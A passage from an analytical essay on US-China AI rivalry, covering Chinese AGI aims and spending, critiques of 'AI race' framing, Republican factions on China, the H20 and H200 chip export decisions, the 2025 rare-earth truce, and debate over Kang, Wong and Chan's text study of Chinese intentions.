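Some of the confusion comes from translation. Chinese policy documents often use a term that means "general artificial intelligence", which English versions sometimes translate as AGI. Luong explains that the term refers to AI with broad abilities, which may or may not match human ones. A Chinese plan that uses the term is therefore not necessarily a plan to build a machine that surpasses everyone. Still, William Hannas and colleagues at CSET have argued for years that China is pursuing general AI by several routes, including research modelled on the brain. The 2017 plan did call for breakthroughs in "brain-inspired intelligence" by 2030.

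Company leaders are much more explicit. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was its first aim, and that September he described a path to artificial superintelligence. Such talk also attracts engineers and raises share prices, as it does in California. Tang Jie co-founded the AI company Z.ai, which also aims at AGI, but in the party's main newspaper he wrote that China's good training data was scattered and stressed Xi's call to combine AI with the real economy. Both messages may be sincere, but either one alone would give a misleading idea of what Chinese laboratories are trying to do.

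Spending figures are evidence against an all-out race. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion of capital investments in 2025, while China's main cloud companies made less than $40 billion. A Bank of America estimate put Chinese spending at up to $98 billion, still less than a third of the four American companies' total. Bloomberg Intelligence, the source of the lower Chinese figure, expected the gap to widen in 2026, with the four American companies spending more than $400 billion and Chinese spending staying flat. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 33 times as many as the 1.5 × 10²⁵ estimated for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

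Low spending could reflect Beijing's preferences or its lack of chips, and Luong leaves the question open. DeepSeek's complaint about chip bans suggests that at least one company would have trained larger models if it could. But data centres in some regions where local governments subsidise electricity were running at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity. A government desperate to build AGI would presumably have tried to use the spare capacity, although many of the chips there may be too old or too poorly connected to train large models.

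The openness of Chinese models is better evidence against a race for decisive advantage. The number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, and by the end of that year developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. If Beijing thought these systems were close to becoming a decisive weapon, it would hardly let American start-ups download them. But a company that is behind gains more from openness than a leader does, because it wins users and undercuts rivals who charge. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model. If Chinese companies stopped releasing the weights of their best models as they caught up, that would suggest openness had been a tactic for catching up.

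Official statements that China wants useful AI and not superintelligence deserve less weight than the evidence above, since a government with a secret programme would say the same. But a secret programme would still need chips, electricity and researchers, which are harder to hide than documents. The evidence up to early 2026 fits a state that mainly wants AI throughout its economy and companies that want AGI as soon as they can afford it, though the state could still change its mind. Xi met Liang and other business leaders in February 2025, so the party had certainly noticed DeepSeek, but the main policy that followed was AI Plus.

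### The critics of race language and their opponents

Criticism of the race narrative began soon after China's 2017 plan. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the risks of talking about a race from the risks of having one. People who believe they are racing may cut corners on safety and stop talking to the other side, even if the other side isn't racing. Paul Scharre made a similar case in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), arguing that the greater danger for each country was that fear of falling behind would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

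Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, arguing that there was little evidence of China racing to superintelligence, but that American policies based on that belief could cause it to do so. In terms of the first game, he was claiming that *q* was low and that American racing would raise it.

Some of those who spread the idea of an AI race also profited from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Andreessen, who invests in AI, wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win global dominance. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI supplied data to American laboratories and the Pentagon, took out a full-page advertisement telling Trump that America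 must win "the AI war". Their financial interest explains why they repeated the claim so often, but it doesn't show that the claim was false.

The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang objects to the wider view of the rivalry as a contest between two opposed systems. In a 2021 essay she called it a clash of two "Gilded Ages", in which both countries were struggling with inequality and corruption after decades of rapidly growing wealth. She argues that each government has more to gain from fixing its own problems than from beating the other, though a hawk could agree with her about inequality and still worry about China's missiles.

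Jeffrey Ding's objection is more specific to technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have overtaken others more by spreading a general-purpose technology throughout their economy than by inventing it or dominating one new industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading industrial power because it used machine tools widely and trained many ordinary engineers. If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead in developing the most advanced systems matters much less than how many firms use AI well, and the contest will last for decades.

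This makes the rivalry slower but doesn't end it. Ding's earlier work found that China was worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it, which should reassure Americans. Luong, however, thinks China's factories give it a growing advantage in deployment. Using AI models on production lines generates data that improves the next models, and much of this work needs only small models and ordinary chips, so she doubts that controls on advanced chips can stop it. Both could be right if China has improved since the years Ding studied, or if its advantage in factories doesn't extend to offices and hospitals.

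Those who think the race is real can reasonably reply to Ding that earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to learn how to use them, while an AI system able to replace an engineer would bring much of the skill with it. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on AI differing from earlier technologies in this way. Believers in the race can also tell critics who say Beijing is not trying that a government can change its priorities at least as fast as Google caught up in AI. Aschenbrenner notes that Google seemed far behind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and was a serious competitor a year and a half later. But Google already had chips, data centres and many of the world's best researchers, and China's shortage of chips would make a similar recovery slower.

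The two sides disagree less about current Chinese policy than they may seem to. Someone who thinks Beijing is mostly pursuing AI adoption can still favour racing if they expect the winner to take all. Ding's historical cases and the critics' doubts about decisive advantage therefore challenge the case for racing more than further quotations from Chinese planning documents could.

### Measuring what race language does

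People have argued about whether race language changes policy much more than they have measured it. The Trump administration used the race to justify removing regulations in July 2025, but it had wanted fewer regulations anyway. The "hawkflation" that Cerny and Truex heard about in interviews also makes it harder to tell when a Chinese threat is the real reason for a policy.

In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how different ways of framing AI development affect public opinion. Some respondents read a short article urging the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Others read one about the dangers of an arms race or one about humanity's common interests, and a control group read no article. All respondents then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened the arms race, and how much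 they agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

Americans weakly supported both cooperation and military investment, and many saw no conflict between them. Only respondents who had read about the dangers of an arms race clearly favoured cooperation over investment. Reading the article about staying ahead did not clearly shift opinion towards investment, which is some evidence against the fear that a single exposure to race language makes the public more hawkish. But Zhang and Dafoe had first told all the respondents, including the control group, that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so their experiment cannot show what people would have thought if nobody had mentioned one.

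## The hawks' quarrels over the goal and over selling chips, 2024 and 2025

Americans who call AI a race with China seldom say what winning the wider rivalry would mean. Matt Pottinger and Mike Gallagher did say in "No Substitute for Victory", their April 2024 attack in *Foreign Affairs* on Biden's policy of managing the competition. They wrote that winning would mean China's rulers giving up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends, and the Chinese people beginning to explore forms of government that do not rely on repression at home and hostility abroad. They called a China free from communist dictatorship "the only workable destination".

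They wanted to raise defence spending from about 3 percent of American output to 4 or even 5 percent, and to spend an extra $20 billion a year for five years on deterring an attack on Taiwan. They also wanted Washington to end China's normal trade status and cut off its access to Western technology, with controls like those on chips extended to fields such as quantum computing and biotechnology. They ruled out war, subversion and forcible regime change. They expected relations with Beijing to worsen before they improved, as relations with Moscow had under Ronald Reagan.

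### A shared view of the threat and a dispute about risk

*Foreign Affairs* printed three replies that summer under the title *What Does America Want From China?* Rush Doshi agreed that Beijing was trying to surpass the United States in technology and preparing for a war over Taiwan. He also liked the proposed special fund for deterrence, but he called the plan as a whole "a bad bet".

Doshi doubted that the party would collapse under pressure, because China is richer relative to the United States than any other rival in a century and is deeply tied into the world economy. He warned that if Beijing concluded that Washington wanted to end party rule, it would have little reason to hold back. Even if the party fell, the result might disappoint, since the end of communism in Russia eventually led to Putin. Doshi also argued that Pottinger and Gallagher had revived engagement's old hope of a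 more liberal China, but with toughness instead of trade as the means.

His own goals were to keep any single power from dominating Asia, preserve America's economic and technological lead, and support the region's democracies. None of these requires a different government in Beijing. He would combine them with "tactical reassurance", telling Beijing what the United States is and is not doing on specific issues such as technology and Taiwan.

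The two sides hardly differed over chips. Pottinger and Gallagher praised the October 2022 rule, and Doshi listed tighter chip controls among Biden's achievements. But they would have explained the controls to Beijing differently. Doshi would have presented them as a limit on particular technologies, while Pottinger and Gallagher saw them as part of a campaign to weaken the party's power.

The hawks disagreed more seriously over how Beijing responds to pressure. In their answer to the critics, Pottinger and Gallagher wrote that Marxist-Leninist dictatorships become more aggressive as they become more comfortable. They quoted Richard Pipes, a historian and Reagan adviser, who argued in 1984 that the Soviet regime would become less aggressive only if it failed and worried about its ability to govern. This contradicts Brands and Beckley, who expect China to be most dangerous when it starts to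 fail. The Soviet record partly supports both views. Moscow invaded Afghanistan in 1979, when its economy was already slowing, and withdrew ten years later, when it was in much worse shape. ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?*, a commentary on the exchange, adds that Reagan's pressure led to a nuclear scare in 1983 and succeeded only because Mikhail Gorbachev, whose example Xi despises, came to power.

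Pottinger and Gallagher also used Doshi's book against him. He had written that China often answers accommodation with hostility or larger demands, and that it grows bolder when America looks weak. But a government can respect American strength and still gamble if it thinks Washington means to remove it from power, so Doshi can want a strong America with limited aims without contradicting his book. His position is weaker on whether Beijing would believe the aims were limited. Pottinger and Gallagher pointed out that it distrusted Washington even during engagement.

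Suppose, for illustration, that careful management carries a 1 percent risk of war each year, or 26 percent over thirty years. Suppose confrontation carries a 3 percent annual risk for five years, after which the party gives up and the annual risk falls to 0.2 percent. The thirty-year risk is then 18 percent. If the party doesn't give up and the annual risk stays at 3 percent, the thirty-year risk is 60 percent. With these invented numbers, confrontation makes war less likely only if its chance of success is above about 80 percent.

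Pottinger and Gallagher would say that the numbers rest on an assumption they reject, because they think weakness invites attack and managing the rivalry is the riskier policy. In *The high cost of failing to contain China* (The Washington Post, 2024), they complained that the columnist Fareed Zakaria had set out the risks of countering China but not those of failing to act. The complaint is fair, but their policy could be very dangerous if they are wrong about how the party reacts to pressure, and their evidence on that point comes almost entirely from one other country.

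### The objections from outside the hawks' camp

Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist then at Cornell University, and James Steinberg, a deputy secretary of state under Obama, wrote the second reply. They thought outside pressure was as likely to strengthen authoritarian rule as to weaken it, because leaders can respond by appealing to nationalism, and they asked why nuclear-armed rulers would give up power without a fight. They also cited a 2023 survey, commissioned by two advocacy groups, in which 76 percent of American voters saw China as a competitor and only 21 percent as an enemy. Voters' opinions matter to a plan that would need decades of public support, though they are not evidence about Beijing.

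Weiss and Steinberg mostly disputed the policy's effects, while Paul Heer, the former intelligence officer, disputed claims about Beijing's intentions. He thought China ruthlessly seeks more power, wealth and influence relative to the United States, but that its leaders know global hegemony would be too expensive and probably unachievable. He therefore saw no plan to break up the West.

Part of this dispute concerned two remarks by Xi. In January 2021 he told party officials that time was on China's side and that "chaos" in the world was likely to continue. Pottinger and Gallagher took this to mean that Xi welcomes disorder, while Heer thought Xi was confident in spite of it. The difference matters because only a leader who benefits from disorder has a motive to cause it. In March 2023 Xi told Putin that the two of them were driving changes unseen in a hundred years. Heer suspected a mistranslation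 because the English version came from a Russian interpreter. Pottinger and Gallagher replied that they had checked the recording and that the Mandarin matched the English. Their reply answers the point about translation well, but an offhand farewell on a doorstep is weak evidence of a strategy.

If Heer is right about Beijing's aims, Pottinger and Gallagher's programme is unnecessary as well as risky. Doshi mostly agrees with Pottinger and Gallagher about those aims and sees a real threat, but considers their programme too risky. Better intelligence about what Beijing wants could therefore settle their argument with Heer, but would do much less to settle the one with Doshi.

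### Greer's map of Republican views

Trump's return to office moved the argument about goals into the Republican Party. Tanner Greer's *Obscurity by Design* (2025), a report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, sorts the views of Trump's supporters into eight schools. Greer drew on their essays, speeches and podcasts, and on more than thirty off-the-record interviews with congressional aides, think-tank staff, former officials and people nominated for the new administration. The schools are simplifications, and many people fall between two of them.

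Greer found two separate debates, one about geopolitics and one about economics, and drew a diagram for each. The geopolitical diagram shows disagreement over how much the United States can still do and whether foreign policy should mainly pursue power or values.

| | Confident about American power | Doubtful about American power |
|---|---|---|
| Power comes first | Primacists: keep America's alliances around the world and pay for the forces they need | Prioritizers: concentrate on China, give up other commitments and aim for a stable détente |
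| Values come first | Crusaders: defend a free order against a communist system that cannot coexist with it | Culture Warriors: stop defending a liberal order abroad that resembles the one they oppose at home |

Elbridge Colby is the best-known Prioritizer, and Greer counts Miles Yu among the Crusaders. The questions in the economic diagram are what the United States must win at and whether its officials are competent to help.

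| | Wants a broad revival of manufacturing | Wants to lead in new technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts government to steer industry | Industrialists: subsidies and planning, for steel as well as chips | Techno-nationalists: state support for a short list of strategic industries |
| Distrusts government | Trade Warriors: tariffs, which need few officials | Dynamists: fewer regulations and closer ties with Silicon Valley |

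A person's place on one diagram does not reliably predict their place on the other. Marco Rubio and JD Vance worked closely on industrial policy in the Senate, but Rubio also sponsored laws on Hong Kong and forced labour in Xinjiang that Greer finds it hard to imagine Vance sponsoring. Officials also tended to specialise. One who worked on economics said of the military balance, "I export all of my thinking on that to Bridge Colby".

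Greer names chip controls among the disputes that cut across the schools, so a hawk's school doesn't determine their view on selling the H20. In *The Eight Tribes of Trump and China*, on his blog The Scholar's Stage, he makes one exception, calling Techno-nationalists the keenest on export controls. Many of them have national security backgrounds and think there may be only a few years left to prepare for a war. The other schools' premises still make some positions more likely. Dynamists want America to lead in AI but dislike licensing rules, and some work in the industry that wants to sell. Trade Warriors would naturally treat a chip ban like a tariff, as something to trade away for a better deal. Industrialists would presumably care more about where companies make chips than about who buys them.

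Among the geopolitical schools, Crusaders have the most reason to refuse every sale, because any sale strengthens the regime they blame for the conflict. Primacists would want to protect America's military lead and would expect allies to help. Prioritizers would hold back whatever helps Chinese forces near Taiwan, but could allow sales of less advanced chips in pursuit of détente. Culture Warriors have little stake, except that they distrust the officials who would run the controls. Because the two debates are separate, one person can hold views that conflict on chip sales. A Crusader who is also a Dynamist, for example, has good reasons both to ban the H20 and to oppose government interference with Nvidia.

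Greer found that these debates had little to do with China. He rarely heard serious argument about Chinese intentions. Everyone he interviewed could discuss how Beijing might react to a policy, but nobody raised the subject unprompted. In his view, whether a Republican wanted victory or détente depended more on their opinion of American power than of China. He thought the economic schools would recommend much the same policies even if the Communist Party collapsed tomorrow.

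Shared assumptions may explain part of this silence. People who all think Beijing is hostile have no need to argue about it, and Greer notes that everyone agreed China was the country's most significant foreign problem. He also gives no counts, and readers cannot check anonymous interviews. But Pottinger and Doshi disagreed about Chinese reactions, and a party planning a long contest would benefit from discussing them.

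### The H20, banned and then licensed

According to Greer, Trump liked to have advisers with opposing views and to choose the winner himself. Greer warned in March 2025 that advisers who lost one day might win the next, and this soon happened with chip policy.

The administration began by tightening the controls. On 9 April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect speed. Nvidia (2025) told its investors that the officials cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The new requirement covered memory, the H20's main strength, which the 2023 limits had left out. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld) reported that the requirement also applied to AMD's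 MI308. Nvidia lost $4.5 billion on inventory and orders it no longer needed.

On 13 May the Commerce Department said it would rescind Biden's diffusion rule, which had set chip quotas for most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Neither reason concerns Beijing's aims. The bureau promised a replacement, and the same day it warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend chips or letting American chips train Chinese AI models. By late July officials were debating whether to write a replacement, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025).

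By then the administration had also changed its mind about the H20. In July it told Nvidia it would approve sales, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a bargain over Chinese rare-earth magnets. Officials issued the first licences in August and said they expected the government to receive 15 percent of the revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies. Nvidia warned that such a payment could lead to lawsuits. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the government never published a rule requiring the payment.

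If the H20 was dangerous in a Chinese supercomputer in April, giving Washington 15 percent of the sale price in August did not reduce the danger. A defender of the deal could say that the ban had always been leverage, or that the danger was small enough to accept in exchange for magnets that American factories needed immediately. Both defences are reasonable, but neither relies on a new judgement about what China wants.

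### Rare earths and the Busan truce

Beijing also had leverage, because China refines most of the world's rare earths. In response to the April tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets made with them. Carmakers abroad began to run short of them within weeks.

On 29 September the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by firms already on it, which added thousands of subsidiaries. On 9 October China's commerce ministry announced much wider export controls. They covered five more metals, as well as goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The controls applied to foreign factories much as the American rules against Huawei did. The ministry planned to review exports for the most advanced chips case by case. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff.

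Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. According to a White House fact sheet of 1 November, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on critical minerals. The detailed terms listed in Thompson Hine's *U.S. and China Reach Deal to Ease Trade Tensions* (2025) are weaker. China would suspend the October measures and issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. Lowenkron (2025) reported that China would also end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain.

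The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points from 10 November. It kept another 10 percent tariff in place and delayed a higher one until 10 November 2026, according to EY's *US President announces new trade and economic deal with China* (2025). Washington also suspended the September rule on subsidiaries for a year. Each government therefore kept the legal power to restore its restrictions.

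A hawk can argue that Beijing must have drafted such elaborate controls long before September and was waiting for a chance to use them. A dove can reply that Beijing announced them ten days after an American escalation and suspended them once Washington suspended its own rule. Both may be right, since a government that expects pressure prepares its response in advance. Either way, Beijing learned that the threat worked. Pottinger and Gallagher had warned in 2024 that the United States could contain China's army and still lose if China held the West hostage economically, and the events of October made that warning much more convincing.

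### Approval of the H200

The United States made no concessions on AI chips at Busan, but on 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China. The US government would take 25 percent, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would stay off limits.

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it has the same total processing performance, 6.7 times that of the H20. In eight months the administration had gone from banning a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market to approving one that Nvidia had not weakened. The truce, pressure from Nvidia and the arrival of better American chips explain the change much more easily than anything learned about Beijing's intentions in those months.

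The 25 percent also got a firmer legal basis than the 15 percent had. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) says that its first H200 licence, from February 2026, allows sales of small amounts to specific customers and requires an inspection in the United States before shipment. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they must enter the United States for the inspection, and the government can then charge an import tariff.

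### The case for keeping China dependent

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, thought selling chips to China would serve American power better than withholding them. Nvidia's chips run on its own software, CUDA, which most AI developers learn early. A company that has written its programs for CUDA must rewrite and retest many of them before it can use Huawei's chips. Most firms in China will probably put off that work as long as they can buy from Nvidia. If they can't, they will have to switch, and Huawei's software will improve and its revenue grow as they do. Sacks feared that Huawei would use a protected home market to grow large enough to compete with Nvidia abroad.

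Nvidia made the same case to investors. In the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), finance chief Colette Kress said the company wanted to win over every developer and that American AI technology could become the world standard. Nvidia later said in its annual report that losing the Chinese market had helped competitors build larger communities of developers and customers.

Nvidia profits from this argument, but Kress thought the company could ship only $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a quarter, adding 4 to 9 percent to the $54 billion it expected from everything else. It is therefore hard to claim that American chip research would suffer badly without Chinese customers.

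A version of the argument also appeals to people who are neither hawks nor chip sellers. In *Should the US pursue a new Cold War with China?*, a written debate at the Brookings Institution, Patricia Kim asked what leverage Washington would have over dangerous uses of technology once China could match America without Western help.

### The case for denial

Members of both parties in Congress opposed selling the H20 to China. The Republican senator John Kennedy told Semafor that allowing it was "a huge mistake" because it only helped China. Chuck Schumer and other Democratic senators wrote to Lutnick that the controls were needed to keep America's lead in computing power. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, who signed a separate letter of protest, compared Silicon Valley with the Wall Street firms that, in his view, had shaped China policy for decades and enriched the Chinese Communist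 Party.

The strongest argument against selling the chips is that Chinese factories cannot make enough good AI chips, so each one Nvidia sells adds to what Chinese companies, and perhaps the army, can do. On this view, Beijing will not abandon its drive for self-sufficiency just because it can buy from Nvidia. It can use American chips to build good AI now and replace them when Huawei's are ready. The United States would then have given up a real advantage in return for a dependence that Beijing will end when it chooses.

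Some Republicans were undecided. Todd Young did not want China to have nearly leading chips, but he also didn't want Huawei to supply them instead. Mike Rounds asked whether denying China chips would make it develop its own faster, and he seemed willing to sell it second-rate ones. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of its annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied against it, and Congress left it out of the final law.

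### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Much of this quarrel is about one quantity. Let *S* be the computing power of the chips that Nvidia sells to China, and *d* the share of it that replaces Chinese chips which buyers would otherwise have got. Then

increase in China's compute = *S*(1 − *d*)

sales lost by Chinese chipmakers = *S* × *d*

If *d* is 0.9, selling barely helps Chinese AI and takes much business from Huawei, as Huang and Sacks hope. If *d* is 0.1, China gets nearly all the extra computing power and Huawei loses few sales. *d* depends mainly on whether Huawei can sell everything it makes. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chinese firms would probably have bought all of those whether or not Nvidia was selling, so *d* was probably low in 2025 and the case for denial was stronger in the short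 run.

This could change if Huawei one day makes more chips than it can sell. Each Nvidia chip sold in China would then take an order from Huawei, and a ban would deny China much less. The case for selling therefore improves as Chinese chips improve. The formula also leaves out software. Even when *d* is low, a Chinese engineer who keeps using CUDA is not helping to improve Huawei's alternative.

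| Question | What sellers expect | What supporters of denial expect | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Nvidia's sales replace Chinese chips? | Huawei loses orders | Huawei still sells all it makes | Huawei's output, prices and unsold stock |
| Does CUDA hold on to Chinese developers? | Firms with Nvidia chips put off moving to Huawei | They prepare to move anyway | The chips that Chinese firms use for new models |
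| Will Beijing accept dependence? | It lets firms buy what they like | It allows imports only until its own chips are ready | Customs figures and official buying instructions |
| Does a shortage of chips hold back Chinese AI? | A little | A lot | Idle capacity, and the models that follow large deliveries |
| Can licences keep chips from the army? | Yes, with known customers and inspections | No, because chips move on after delivery | Military purchasing records and audits of data centres |

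Outsiders can check some of these better than others. Chinese developers often say what hardware they used, though firms with smuggled chips have reason to lie. Military use is the hardest to observe, and inspecting a chip in the United States before shipment doesn't show where it goes afterwards.

The H20 was an early test of whether Beijing would accept dependence on American chips. Lutnick had said on television in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which was a poor way to win customers because their government already feared such dependence. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, and sales under the August licences brought in only about $60 million, 3 percent of the low end of what Kress had thought possible for a single quarter. This result counts against Huang and Sacks, whose plan needs Beijing to let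 Chinese companies choose for themselves, but it is not conclusive, because some buyers may have been waiting for a better chip. When Nvidia published its annual report in early 2026, it had a licence to sell the H200 but did not yet know whether China would let any in.

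## Testing claims about Chinese intentions, 2025 and 2026

When Tanner Greer interviewed Republicans for his March 2025 report, he rarely heard a serious argument about what Beijing wants. Academics began one that summer, when David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan called the prevailing view of China in Washington "dangerously wrong" in "What Does China Want?", an *International Security* article. They listed Colby, Doshi, Friedberg, Brands, Beckley and Lighthizer among those who hold that view, along with Stephen Walt, who is not a hawk but has written that China would like to dominate Asia.

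### Three phrases in 12,000 articles

Kang, Wong and Chan chose texts that carry the party's authority: the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the party's Central Committee; speeches by Xi and other senior officials; and *Qiushi*, a magazine that explains new party policies. According to the introduction that Pekingnology reprints, they used software to track China's stated goals in about 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches. They paid particular attention to three phrases.

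One was "struggle", a word from the party's revolutionary past that foreigners can easily take as a threat. According to a reader's summary on the website of the Sinica Podcast, which interviewed the three scholars, they found that the word overwhelmingly refers to domestic problems such as corruption and poverty.

Another was "the East is rising and the West is declining", which hawks cite as a sign that Xi sees a chance to overtake the United States. In *What China Doesn't Want*, a shorter *Foreign Affairs* version of the argument, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) reported that the phrase had appeared in only 32 *People's Daily* articles. They think it describes the world without setting a goal, and that leaders mostly use it to argue for a stronger state at home. When Xi uses it, he often adds the third phrase, that China has no intention of replacing the United States.

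They also examined 176 speeches from 2012 to 2024 in which Xi mentioned the United States, and found that cooperation was the dominant theme. In 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers, they found no wish for China to become a hegemon that sets the world's rules alone.

"What Does China Want?", a 2025 paper by David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan, concludes that China is a status quo power whose leaders worry more about stability at home than about expansion. They think its aims are clear (borders, sovereignty and foreign trade) and that almost all of them date back at least to the Qing dynasty, which fell in 1912. They also think the aims have stayed limited, although China's economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023. If they are right, the American military build-up in the Pacific is unnecessary and could provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent.

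The term "status quo power" makes this conclusion sound more comforting than it is, because Taiwan is one of the limited aims. The People's Republic has never governed the island, so taking it would change the lives of more than 20 million people. Kang and colleagues answer that the rest of the world has agreed, at least diplomatically, that Taiwan is Chinese. That claim is too strong, since Washington has only "acknowledged" Beijing's position and has never endorsed it. Kang and colleagues agree with Colby that Beijing wants Taiwan, but unlike him they think it would stop there.

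### Why speeches to a home audience might count

The obvious objection is that the three scholars looked for China's intentions in its own propaganda. Their best answer is that Beijing repeats these messages to its own people, in primary schools, on the evening news and in party training, whereas a government risks little by saying peaceful things only to foreigners. They argue that even if the messages are a disguise, they show what China wants its people to believe. Pekingnology adds that telling 1.4 billion people a story constrains leaders, who will suffer politically if they visibly contradict it later.

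Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, a political scientist at the University of Kent, was one of several scholars who wrote to the journal in reply. In *The Challenges of Asking "What China Wants"* (2026), he welcomed the challenge to the conventional view but objected that the data show only "what China says it wants". What the party wants its people to believe may also differ from what its leaders believe. The article he was answering concedes that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric.

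Hitler's prewar propaganda supports both sides. In November 1938 he told German newspaper editors in private that circumstances had forced him to talk almost only of peace for years, and he worried that many Germans had come to believe it. Peaceful propaganda at home was therefore compatible with plans for conquest, although it made those plans harder to carry out. The example tests the method of inferring intentions from domestic propaganda and does not imply that Xi resembles Hitler.

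The constraint is probably weakest over Taiwan, where war is most likely, because Beijing's claim to be peaceful has never covered Taiwan and it openly reserves the right to use force there. A government that controls the press can also rename what it does, as Russia did when it called its 2022 invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation" and jailed people who called it a war.

A reader of Pekingnology suspected that official Chinese texts would look much the same even if Beijing did seek hegemony. Rising powers have seldom announced that they wanted to dominate others. They have talked about protecting trade, recovering lost land or resisting someone else's empire, as Japan did when it offered Asia a "co-prosperity sphere".

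The peaceful texts should then change a reader's mind very little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government with limited aims has a 95 percent chance of filling its newspapers with peaceful language, and a government seeking hegemony has an 80 percent chance. A reader who first thought the two equally likely should, after seeing such language, raise the chance of limited aims from 50 percent to only 54 percent. Reading 12,000 articles instead of 12 would hardly change that estimate, because the same party approves them all.

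Pekingnology asks why analysts treat Beijing's hostile statements as sincere and its peaceful ones as lies. The same numbers give a partial reason. A government seeking hegemony would use hostile language 20 percent of the time, and one with limited aims only 5 percent of the time, so hearing such language should raise the estimated chance of hegemonic aims from 50 to 80 percent. But 5 percent may be much too low, because a nervous government with limited aims also has reason to sound fierce.

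### What a word count can miss

The journal printed the letters and a reply from Kang, Wong and Chan in its summer 2026 issue, under the title *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026). The critics were Gruffydd-Jones, Rush Doshi, Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou of the Swedish Defence University, and Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall, who wrote a joint letter.

Ghiselli and Hall object that Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms such as "certain countries", "hegemonism" or "external forces", so a search for "the United States" misses many of the attacks. The 176 speeches in which Xi named the United States probably include many given to American visitors or at summits, where any leader would talk about cooperation. If so, the search favoured his friendlier speeches.

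This is a serious problem for the finding about cooperation but less of one for the overall conclusion, because a government can resent American power without wanting to take America's place. The frightened leadership that Scobell and He describe would complain about "hegemonism" just as often as an ambitious one.

Counting uses of the phrase about East and West raises a similar difficulty. An earlier study, China Leadership Monitor's *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline*, reported finding no open source that quoted Xi directly and unambiguously using it. But many Chinese sources link it to an expression that Xi does use, "great changes unseen in a century", which became much more common after December 2017. The phrase may be rare mainly because officials can say much the same thing more politely.

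*We want to know what China wants*, published in Pearls and Irritations, reports that Doshi and other critics accused the three scholars of cherry-picking and of treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Doshi's study of party texts had reached the opposite conclusion by tracking changes in a few authoritative phrases, while Kang and colleagues gave more weight to how often leaders repeat a theme. Frequency is a good guide to a government's daily concerns but a poor one to rare and important decisions, because leaders could mention poverty in a thousand public speeches and a plan for Asia in a single secret one.

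Close reading also has problems. Kang and colleagues write that Xi mentioned foreign policy in his July 2021 speech on the party's hundredth anniversary only to oppose aggressive actions overseas. But Xi also promised "a new type of international relations" and more work on the Belt and Road construction programme, and warned that foreigners who tried to bully China would run into a "great wall of steel". Their account omits these passages, though none of them is a call for hegemony. Xi had also told the 2017 party congress that China would become a global leader in national strength and international influence by mid-century.

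The party's lessons for its own members can also support the opposite reading. The Asan Forum's *The Persistent, Soaring Ambitions of Xi Jinping's "New Era"* draws on official study guides to Xi's thought, including one from 2021 in which the Central Propaganda Department boasts that China industrialised in a few decades when developed countries took hundreds of years. The article interprets such passages as a claim to a new posture in the world. But a party that justifies its rule by its economic record would also be expected to make such boasts, so they are ambiguous evidence of ambitions abroad.

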